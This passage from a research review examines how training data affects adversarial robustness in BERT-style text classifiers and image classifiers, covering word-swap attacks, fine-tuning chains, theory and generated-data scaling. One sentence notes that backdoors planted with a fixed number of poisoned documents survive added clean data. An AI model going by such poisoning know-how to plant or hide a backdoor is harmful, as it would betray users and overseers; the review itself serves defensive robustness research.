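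They used nine public collections of text: AG News, two versions of Amazon reviews, two of Yelp reviews, DBpedia, Yahoo Answers, Banking77 (questions from bank customers) and a set of tweets labelled by emoji. From these they drew 500 subsets, each with 900 texts for training and 100 for validation. They fine-tuned a model on each subset and attacked it on 100 test texts from the same collection. They averaged the attack success rate over four attacks: TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack, which swap words, and DeepWordBug, which alters characters. They mostly tested BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with improved pre-training, but also ELECTRA, GPT-2 and BART.

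They described each subset by 13 numbers, several of which measure properties on Xiong and colleagues' list, such as separation and density.

| Aspect of the data | Features |
|---|---|
| Position of the texts when a sentence encoder turns each into 512 numbers | Mean distance between classes; Fisher's discriminant ratio; Calinski–Harabasz index; Davies–Bouldin index; number of clusters |
| Labels | Number of classes; skewness; kurtosis (how peaked the distribution is) |
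| Difficulty | Error rate of a small character-based network |
| Tokens | Average, minimum and maximum per text; number of different tokens |

They then fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the attack success rate from these features. In one test, they repeatedly fitted it on 80% of the subsets and predicted the success rate for the rest. In a harder test, they fitted it on subsets from five collections, used two more for validation, and predicted the success rate for the last two. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

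| Model | Collections seen before | New collections |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| RoBERTa | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| ELECTRA | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| GPT-2 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| BART | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The results in the first column are less impressive than they look, because all the subsets from one collection share the same test texts. A predictor can therefore get roughly the right answer just by identifying the collection. This probably explains how the error can be as low as 2.2 points, even though testing on 100 texts gives a single attack's success rate a standard error of up to 5 points.

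The second column is better evidence. For BERT and RoBERTa, the forest explained about 89% and 90% of the variation in attack success on new collections. But there were only nine collections, and the two Amazon sets resemble each other, as do the two Yelp sets, so a new collection may have been similar to one the forest was trained on. Gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, was less accurate, with errors of 12.8 points for BERT and 17.6 for RoBERTa, while plain linear regression did about as well as the forest.

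A predictor fitted on some models also worked fairly well on others. Dang and colleagues tested this with BERT, RoBERTa and their two compressed versions. When they fitted the predictor on three of these models and tested it on the fourth, the average error was between 4.5 and 7.5 points.

They report that prediction is 30 to 193 times faster than fine-tuning and attacking a model. In the example they break down, the usual procedure took 4,808 seconds and theirs took 153. Nearly all of the saving comes from skipping the attacks, which took 4,677 seconds. Fine-tuning took 131 seconds, slightly less than computing the features. A developer could therefore fine-tune the model and measure its vulnerability directly by running one attack on a few texts.

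The comparison also leaves out the time needed to build the predictor. Collecting the 500 results took 72 hours, or under nine minutes each, compared with 80 minutes in the timing example. Several jobs may have run at once, so the time saved in practice could be smaller.

### What the useful features measure

The most informative features were Fisher's ratio, the Calinski–Harabasz index, the number of different tokens and the number of classes. Models were harder to attack when the training data had a more varied vocabulary and fewer classes. Dang and colleagues suggest that varied text helps a model generalise and that more classes make its decision boundaries more complex.

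What the results say about density is harder to pin down. Fisher's ratio divides the spread between classes, B, by the spread within them, W. The usual Calinski–Harabasz index adjusts this for the number of texts N and classes K:

index = (B / W) × (N − K) / (K − 1)

Both should therefore rise when classes are better separated, yet the paper links robustness to a low Fisher's ratio and a high index. The formula in its appendix has W / B instead of B / W, which would remove the contradiction. The number of classes could also explain it, because a high index may largely mean that there are few classes. With 900 texts, the second factor is 898 for two classes and 68 for fourteen, so the index falls thirteenfold even if B / W stays the same.

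The paper concludes that sparser embeddings, in which the texts are more scattered, make a model more robust, but the poster by Dang and colleagues for the same work concludes that denser embeddings do. A low Fisher's ratio is consistent with the paper's conclusion, because scatter within a class lowers the ratio, but it can also result from classes lying close together. A developer therefore cannot tell from this work whether to look for denser or sparser data.

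*BERTops* (2022) estimates attack success from the shape of a model's internal representations. Across ten datasets, the rank correlation between its estimates and actual attack success ranged from 0.32 to 0.72 for six attacks. Five of the six correlations were below about 0.65, and with only ten datasets, correlations that low could easily be due to chance.

### From correlation to cause

A feature of the training data can predict robustness without affecting it. In the study by Dang and colleagues, the attacked texts always came from the same collection as the training texts, so models trained on long reviews were also attacked on long reviews. Longer texts give an attacker more words to try changing, regardless of what the model was trained on. The effect of the number of classes is also hard to isolate. A subset of 900 texts has 450 per class with two classes but only about 64 with fourteen,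 and more classes also give the attacker more wrong answers to reach.

They did vary the number of classes directly in two collections, Banking77 and the emoji tweets, by merging the labels into 2 to 14 groups. This kept the source of the texts the same but put unrelated labels together, and they do not report the effect separately. They acknowledge that other confounding factors may remain.

A cleaner test keeps the model, the test texts and the amount of training data fixed and changes only which examples the model learns from. Zheng, Xi and colleagues (2023) did this with BERT in *Characterizing the Impacts of Instances on Robustness*. During an initial training run, they used projected gradient descent to attack each training example, making small changes to the numbers that represent words inside the network, so the altered input did not have to correspond to real words. Some examples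 became steadily harder to attack as training went on, some stayed easy, and others alternated between hard and easy.

They then trained new models on half the data, selected by this behaviour, and attacked them with TextFooler. The datasets were SST-2, which consists of sentences from film reviews, and QQP, which consists of pairs of questions that may or may not have the same meaning.

| Training data | SST-2, clean accuracy | SST-2, under attack | QQP, clean accuracy | QQP, under attack |
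|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 92.1% | 6.1% | 90.1% | 20.8% |
| All examples, adversarial training | 91.7% | 29.4% | 90.2% | 27.4% |
| Most robust half | 91.1% | 23.9% | 75.5% | 28.7% |
| Most changeable half | 91.6% | 17.2% | 88.9% | 20.6% |
| Least robust half | 93.1% | 4.7% | 86.2% | 18.3% |

On SST-2, accuracy under attack varied fivefold depending on which half of the training data the model was trained on. This is good evidence that training data affects robustness. The least robust model was also the most accurate on clean data. On QQP, the gain in robustness was smaller, and clean accuracy fell by almost 15 points.

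This does not confirm that any of the 13 features affects robustness, because Zheng and colleagues chose examples by how a network reacted to them. They describe the robust examples as straightforward and most of the others as ambiguous and hard even for people. A network trained in the normal way fits the straightforward examples quickly and then learns little more from them. When the researchers kept the training loss from falling below 0.2, the same examples made the model more robust.

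Two smaller experiments also changed the data directly. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthetic Text Data Inspection with Provenance Tracking* (2024) trained some models on machine-generated texts whose labels people had checked, and others on random samples. On tweets, checking lowered the DeepWordBug attack's success rate from 50% to 34%. On SST-2, the rate fell only from 61% to 59%, and the texts chosen by four of the eight participants gave no improvement.

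*Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) used text transformations to expand training sets of ten examples per class. Transformations that change a text's label in a known way, such as blending two texts and their labels, raised robustness by 4% on average, while those that keep the label lowered it by 1%. For sentiment classifiers, the extra data raised accuracy by an average of 5% but did not make the models harder to attack, and the correlation between accuracy and robustness was −0.28.

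### Fine-tuning on another dataset first

A developer with few labelled examples may first fine-tune a model on a larger dataset for a related task. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with datasets for detecting hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They fine-tuned ten models on 600 texts for the target task, either directly or after training on 12,000 texts from one of the other datasets. They attacked each model with TextFooler and with A2T, which uses the model's gradients to choose which words to change.

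The table shows attack success rates for four of the models when the target task was detecting gender bias. The rates count only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Model | Attack | No earlier dataset | Political bias first | Hate speech first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | A2T | 25.4% | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| BERT | TextFooler | 61.8% | 77.3% | 71.6% |
| BERT-large | A2T | 33.6% | 33.8% | 27.5% |
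| BERT-large | TextFooler | 63.5% | 73.1% | 70.8% |
| GPT-2 large | A2T | 25.4% | 19.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 large | TextFooler | 66.7% | 66.2% | 64.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | A2T | 26.9% | 32.1% | 23.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | TextFooler | 73.8% | 61.3% | 68.5% |

GPT-2 large shows the sharpest contrast between the two datasets used for earlier training. Under A2T, training first on political bias lowered the attack success rate by a relative 25% (about 6 percentage points), and training first on hate speech raised it by a relative 30% (about 8 points). Under TextFooler, the rate fell slightly in both cases, by a relative 0.7% and 3.8%. BERT became easier to attack in all four comparisons, with relative increases of 16% to 54%.

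The earlier dataset therefore matters, but its effect depends on the model and the attack, and no dataset was consistently good or bad to train on first. Across ten models, three tasks and two attacks, earlier training raised the attack success rate in 88 of 120 comparisons. Larger models tended to change less, although RoBERTa-large became a third easier to attack on political bias. The results have no error bars, and models trained on only 600 texts can differ noticeably from one run to the next, so the smaller differences may be noise.

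Testing with two attacks that both swap words may also hide larger differences. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studied models that rank search results or score chatbot answers. Stronger adversarial training on small edits made the models more robust to those edits, but it often did little against inserted passages and sometimes made attacks that insert passages easier.

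Turbal and colleagues also trained models on all three datasets in turn, then retested them on each. After BERT was trained on the two tasks that followed hate speech, A2T's success rate on hate speech fell from 30.6% to 21.6%. The rate fell because the model had forgotten part of the task, not because it had become more robust. Its clean accuracy fell from 78.1% to 69.9%, while its accuracy under attack barely changed, from 54.3% to 55.0%. The success rate counts only texts the model classifies correctly before an attack, so it no longer included the forgotten texts, many of which an attack would probably have flipped.

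In the same test, making a tenth of the training data adversarial raised BERT's final accuracy under attack by 3 to 4 points on political and gender bias but lowered it by 2.5 points on hate speech.

### Chains of public models

Many developers download a classifier that someone else has fine-tuned and fine-tune it again. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, collected details of 45,688 text classifiers from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Almost two-thirds had an identifiable parent model. The 20 most popular classifiers received 86% of the downloads, so a weakness in one of them could affect many users.

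The study tested 20 models, including ten parent-and-child pairs, with six attacks on 100 texts from each of four review datasets. Average attack success rates ranged from 30% to 78%. The child was easier to attack than the parent in all eight pairs based on BERT or its relatives, but harder to attack in both pairs based on ELECTRA. The paper gives the average rise in success rate for the BERT group as 12.6 points in its introduction and 16.84 in its results. The lower figure may be the average over all ten pairs.

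Qin and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA benefits from its pre-training, in which it learns to spot words that another network has replaced. This is plausible because TextFooler also replaces words, but two pairs are far too few to establish it. The eight BERT pairs are not fully independent, because three share a parent, the financial sentiment classifier FinBERT.

The choice of test texts is a bigger problem. All four datasets contain English reviews labelled positive or negative, but many of the models were built for other tasks or languages. The two largest rises, of more than 30 and 35 points, came from pairs that changed language or task. In one, a detector of hate speech in English tweets became a detector of harassment in Spanish tweets. In the other, FinBERT became a classifier of environmental, social and governance topics. Neither child can give a correct answer about an English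 film review. The ELECTRA models have the same problem, as one pair detects signs of suicidal thoughts and the other works with Malay and English.

Qin and colleagues define the success rate as the share of all altered texts that the model misclassifies, even if it also misclassified the originals. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) and *SemRoDe* (2024) exclude texts that the model misclassified before they were altered, so ordinary mistakes do not count as successful attacks. The gap between BERT and ELECTRA might shrink or disappear with that rule and a test set suited to each model.

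The same doubt applies to the finding that child models inherit weaknesses from their parent models. Attacks on texts that fooled the parent also fooled the child 78.57% of the time according to the results, or 71.3% according to the introduction. The average for ordinary texts was 58.24%. Some of this probably reflects real inheritance, as with medical networks that share ImageNet weights, but a text that both models misread without any attack would also count as an inherited weakness.

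## Amount and curation of training data

In a test on film reviews, BERT became harder to attack when it trained on a well-chosen half of its data. The more common advice is to collect more data, which both theory and experiments with images support. However, the benefit depends heavily on how the developer trains the model and where the extra data comes from.

### Why robust accuracy takes more examples

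Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a dataset can be large enough for high clean accuracy but far too small for robust accuracy. In their data model, each input has d values. Positive examples have mean θ and negative ones have mean −θ, with independent Gaussian noise added to every value. The length of θ is √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size, while the standard deviation σ of the noise can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

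A single training example x with label y is enough to build a classifier that, with high probability, has an error of at most 1% on clean inputs. Its weights are w = yx. Suppose d is 10,000, σ is 5, and every entry of θ is 1 or −1. The weights then have an average size of about 4 and are mostly noise. But the noise largely cancels out over 10,000 values, so the classifier gets fewer than one in 10,000 new inputs wrong.

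An attacker can exploit the noisy weights as well as the useful ones. Changing every input value by ε in the worst direction lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 40,700 here, so an ε of 0.25 lowers the score by about 10,200. Positive inputs score 10,000 on average, so the attack flips the classification of slightly more than half of them. Averaging four training examples halves the noise in the weights and reduces the error under attack to less than 0.1%.

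With 100 million values and σ = 50, one example is still enough for clean inputs, but the averaging classifier needs about 100 examples before it gets even half of the attacked inputs right. The dimension has grown 10,000-fold and the number of examples about 100-fold, which is the square root. In general, averaging gives at most 1% error under attack if

n ≥ constant · ε²√d

for budgets of up to 1/4 that are not extremely small. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. If θ is itself random and n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected error under attack is close to 50%.

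In the proof of this lower limit, let z be the best estimate of θ after n examples. Given the training data, new positive inputs follow a bell curve around z, and new negative inputs follow one of the same shape around −z. If no entry of z exceeds ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract z from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution around zero, so no classifier can do better than guessing. A typical entry of z has size √(n/(σ² + n)), which stays below a small ε until n reaches roughly ε²σ², and σ² is proportional to √d. The limit also includes a logarithm because the largest of z's d entries is somewhat bigger than a typical one.

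This result depends on the type of data. In a second model, the Bernoulli model, every value is either 1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class with a probability slightly above one half. One training example is again enough to classify clean inputs, and a linear classifier again needs roughly √d examples to resist attack. But a classifier that first rounds every value to 1 or −1 removes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example for attacked inputs too. Schmidt and colleagues built a similar step into their MNIST networks, which then needed far fewer training images to become robust. On CIFAR-10, the step made no significant difference.

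They also trained networks on subsets of real datasets. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy as the training set grew. On all of CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network learned to classify the training images correctly even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack, so the main failure was in generalizing robustness to new images.

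### When more data does harm

More data can make an adversarially trained model worse on clean inputs, as Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, proved for some simple cases. Suppose each input is a single number, the class averages are +1 and −1, and the standard deviation is 2. The model has one weight w, limited to the range from −W to W, and its loss is the score multiplied by the label, with the sign reversed. Adversarial training then sets w to either W or −W, with the sign

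sign(u − ε · sign(u))

where u is the average of each training input times its label. With enough data, u approaches 1. If u is above ε, the model gets the correct sign. If u is between 0 and ε, the simulated attack pushes the average past zero, and training reverses the classifier. The table gives the chance of a correct sign that follows from this formula.

| Training budget ε | 1 example | 2 examples | 20 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
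|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 73% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 68% | 60% | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 | 63% | 62% | 34% | 16% | 0.1% |

At an attack budget of 0.5, more data always helps. At 0.9, more data helps, then hurts, then helps again. At 1.2, the budget exceeds the distance from each class average to zero, and more data makes training more likely to choose the wrong sign. A small dataset does better at this budget because its average is noisy enough that training can choose the right sign by chance.

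The linear loss exaggerates this effect because it falls without limit as the score rises. Even so, Min and colleagues found similar behaviour in simulations with soft-margin SVMs. More data raised the clean test loss in these simulations at a budget of 0.7, even though each class average was 1 away from zero in both input values.

A companion paper by three of the same researchers and a fourth compares adversarially trained models with normally trained ones. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that the difference in their clean test loss can grow with the amount of data. If the budget is smaller than the distance μ from each class average to zero, the gap widens at first and eventually shrinks to nothing. It is sure to widen while the number of examples is below

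max( 3/2, 2 · ln(1 / (1 − ε/μ)) ) · (σ/μ)²

In the one-number example, this is 6 examples at a budget of 0.5 and about 18 at 0.9. If the budget is larger than μ, the gap keeps growing towards a fixed limit.

CIFAR-10 results show little sign of this harm at the usual perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues' network has 87.14% clean accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard, while Bunzel calculates an average of 93.65% for the ten most robust models, all of which trained on additional images. Larger networks and better training methods account for some of the improvement. The average is still below the 99.5% reached by the best normally trained model.

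The effect of more data under ordinary training is less clear. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, trained networks without defences on growing subsets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, then added images from a generator. They attacked the test images that each network had classified correctly. As the training set grew, the share still classified correctly after the attack first fell, then rose to a high level. The rise began earliest for MNIST and latest for CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues suggest that a moderate amount of extra data makes the decision boundary more complicated, and that only a very large amount brings it close to the true boundary.

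The later rise may not reflect real robustness. The networks became so confident in their predictions that their gradients almost vanished, which can make a gradient-based attack fail even when some change to the input would cause an error. Sun and colleagues argue that the robustness is real because they used no mechanism designed to hide gradients. But undefended ImageNet networks, trained on over a million images, still fail almost completely at common perturbation budgets. A larger dataset can also contain more wrong labels for a network to fit, and adding clean text does not weaken a backdoor that needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents.

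### Thirty-six vision models

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* covers a much wider range of dataset sizes, from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It compares 36 existing models on ImageNet classification. Across these models, ten times more training data went with an average attack success rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and ten times more parameters with one 13.4 points lower. The fitted line for data is

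attack success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

which gives about 36% for 1.2 million images and 23% for 22 billion.

Most of this apparent benefit may come from model size, since developers tend to train larger models on larger datasets (the correlation between the two sizes was 0.59). When the researchers fitted both together, ten times more data lowered the rate by only 0.46 points, compared with 12.53 for ten times more parameters. On that estimate, going from the smallest dataset (1.2 million images) to the largest (22 billion) would lower the rate by about two points. The models also differ in architecture, training method and image source, so neither fit isolates the effect of data.

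A comparison of CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, gives somewhat better evidence that the amount of training data matters. Among models with the same architecture, those trained on larger datasets were almost always more robust, but the datasets also differed in how developers had collected and filtered the images.

The word "adversarial" in the paper's title is also misleading for readers used to gradient attacks. The tests used random changes to colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric mask, manipulations with objects from another image collection, common image corruptions, and changes of artistic style. None of them used the model's gradients, and the researchers set no limit on the size of the change. A model can handle a patterned overlay or a drawing of a fox well and still fail when an attacker computes a tiny change to fool it. The 3.2 points are therefore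 weak evidence of robust accuracy at a budget such as 8/255.

For some tests, the researchers had only the altered pictures, so they estimated the attack's success rate by comparing accuracy on them with accuracy on similar clean pictures. When they checked this method on attacks where they had both versions, it underestimated the success rate by 3.1 points on average. This error is about as large as the estimated benefit of ten times more data, although the ranking of the models stayed consistent.

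### Curated and uncurated images

DINOv2-G had the lowest attack success rate of the 36 models, at 10.3%. It learned without labels from 142 million curated images. SigLIP2-SO400 has almost the same number of parameters, about 1.14 billion, but did slightly worse despite training on roughly 155 times as many images, taken from the web. The combined fit predicts a rate of about 20% for DINOv2-G based on its model and dataset sizes, twice the actual rate.

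Many CLIP models did worse than the size of their datasets would suggest. The researchers attribute this to poor-quality image and caption pairs from the web, and conclude that curation matters more than volume. This is plausible but untested, because they did not train the same network on curated and uncurated sets of equal size. DINOv2 and CLIP also learn in different ways, and the CLIP models classified ImageNet pictures without further training on ImageNet. Swinv2-L reached 16.8% after training on only 14 million images, which the researchers attribute to its architecture and training procedure.

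One experiment tested a direct change to the training data by fine-tuning ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with geometric masks over half the pictures. The networks became more robust to masks with different shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to masks in new colours. For this kind of attack, covering the right variations seems to matter more than just adding pictures.

### Adding images to CIFAR-10

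Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 offers better evidence about gradient attacks because the attack budget and test images stay the same. Researchers first added real images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10. Most of these images lack reliable labels for the ten classes, so a network trained on CIFAR-10 can label them. RobustBench lists a 2019 network trained with unlabelled data at 59.53% robust accuracy, compared with 44.04% for an earlier network by Mądry and colleagues.

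Later work replaced the real pictures with generated ones. The table gives the leaderboard's results for WideResNet-70-16 networks at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Real images | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
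| 50 million from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The two networks from 2020 come from the same paper, where adding real images raised robust accuracy by almost nine points. Training methods changed in later years, so the other differences do not come from data alone. But better methods have achieved little without extra images. The best listed model trained only on CIFAR-10 reaches 58.09%, and all 37 models above it used additional real or generated images.

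Generated images can help without looking realistic. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), the source of the 66.10% result, reports that even random images drawn from a Gaussian distribution can improve robustness.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same design for the same length of time and varied only the share of generated images, which came from a pool of 50 million. With real images alone, clean accuracy was 77.2% and robust accuracy 56.9%. With equal shares of real and generated images, these rose to 93.3% and 71.3%. Robust accuracy peaked at 73.8% when 90% of the images were generated, and was 73.6% with generated images alone. They measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of projected gradient descent, so AutoAttack would probably give slightly lower figures.

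### Why generated images help

In that experiment, training on real images alone used each of the 50,000 pictures about 1,000 times. Repeating so few pictures encourages robust overfitting. Generated images make it less likely because they are rarely repeated.

A generator can help even when it has learned only from the same 50,000 pictures. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that this was the case for the generator behind the 70.69% result. The generator cannot add facts about the world that its training pictures lack, but it can fill the gaps between them with plausible variations for the classifier to train on.

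In the Gaussian model, no amount of generated data can overcome the limit set by the 2018 theorem, because the theorem covers every learning algorithm, including one that trains a generator and then a classifier. The large gains on CIFAR-10 suggest that ordinary adversarial training was far from such a limit. The original images evidently contained more information about robust classification than a network could extract by training on them directly.

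Some training pipelines use information from outside the original dataset. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a model trained on a million generated images. The filter that chose those images relied on a network trained on 940 million images. Results from such pipelines are weaker evidence that the original dataset was sufficient.

### How far scaling goes

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness depends on the number of images, their quality and the size of the network. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike.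 Their seven sets of images had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. One of the formulas they fitted is

loss = A / N^α + B(1 + FID)^p / D^β + E(1 + FID)^q

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants. The loss combines performance on clean and attacked images. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects the third, which depends only on image quality. For a good generator with an FID of 1.76, the third term is 0.56. With perfect images, it would be 0.48. Beyond a certain point, a developer therefore gains more from a better generator than from more images.

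Image quality also affects how best to use extra computing power. With the worst generator, the most efficient way to use ten times as much computation was to make the network about 5.4 times as large and the dataset about 1.9 times as large. With the generator that scored 1.76, the factors were about 3.6 for the network and 2.7 for the dataset.

The formulas suggested that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large and datasets that were too small. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with 79 million parameters on more images, using the same amount of computation as the previous record-holder, which had 267 million. The smaller network reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. Another network, trained entirely on generated images, reached 71.7%. Their largest network, trained on 300 million different generated images, reached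 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

That network still leads RobustBench, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. Bunzel lists 75.28% for a modified version, but that figure came from the standard AutoAttack test, and a stronger attack adapted to the modification reduced it to 73.10%. The highest published figure appears to be 74.97%, from a vision transformer (a non-convolutional network) by Wu and colleagues that the leaderboard does not include. Its clean accuracy is 95.76%. Wu and colleagues also used generated images, but much of their gain came from enlarging the network and training it for longer. After 2,000 passes, the smaller of their two versions had reached 71.31% and the larger one 72.17%, while the 74.97% result took 10,000 passes.

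Bartoldson and colleagues predict that, with further scaling, robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. This prediction extends far beyond their experiments and assumes similar networks and training methods, so a more efficient method could change it.

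Some of the remaining errors may be impossible to correct because the attack changes what the picture shows. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the network with 73.71% robust accuracy, and on average they named the original class for about 64% of them. If they had recognised all the other attacked images, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. With the help of GPT-4's answers, the team judged 727 of the images invalid because the object was unclear or looked like something from another class. Excluding these images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. This adjustment favours the network, since the team looked for invalid images only among those the network had misclassified.

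Generated data has helped less on CIFAR-100, where each class has only 500 real training images, a tenth as many as in CIFAR-10. The leading network on RobustBench for CIFAR-100 used 50 million generated images and has a robust accuracy of 42.66%. The same approach gave 70.69% on CIFAR-10. Having 100 classes makes the task harder in itself, but the generator also has fewer real images of each class to learn from.

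How much certified defences benefit from more training data depends on the type of model. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* reports that the gains from more generated data eventually diminish for networks whose outputs can change only slowly with the input, unless the networks also grow. The lower quality of the generated images may be part of the reason. In the paper's estimates, randomised smoothing, which bases its guarantee on the model's predictions for many noisy copies of an input, continued to improve well with more data.
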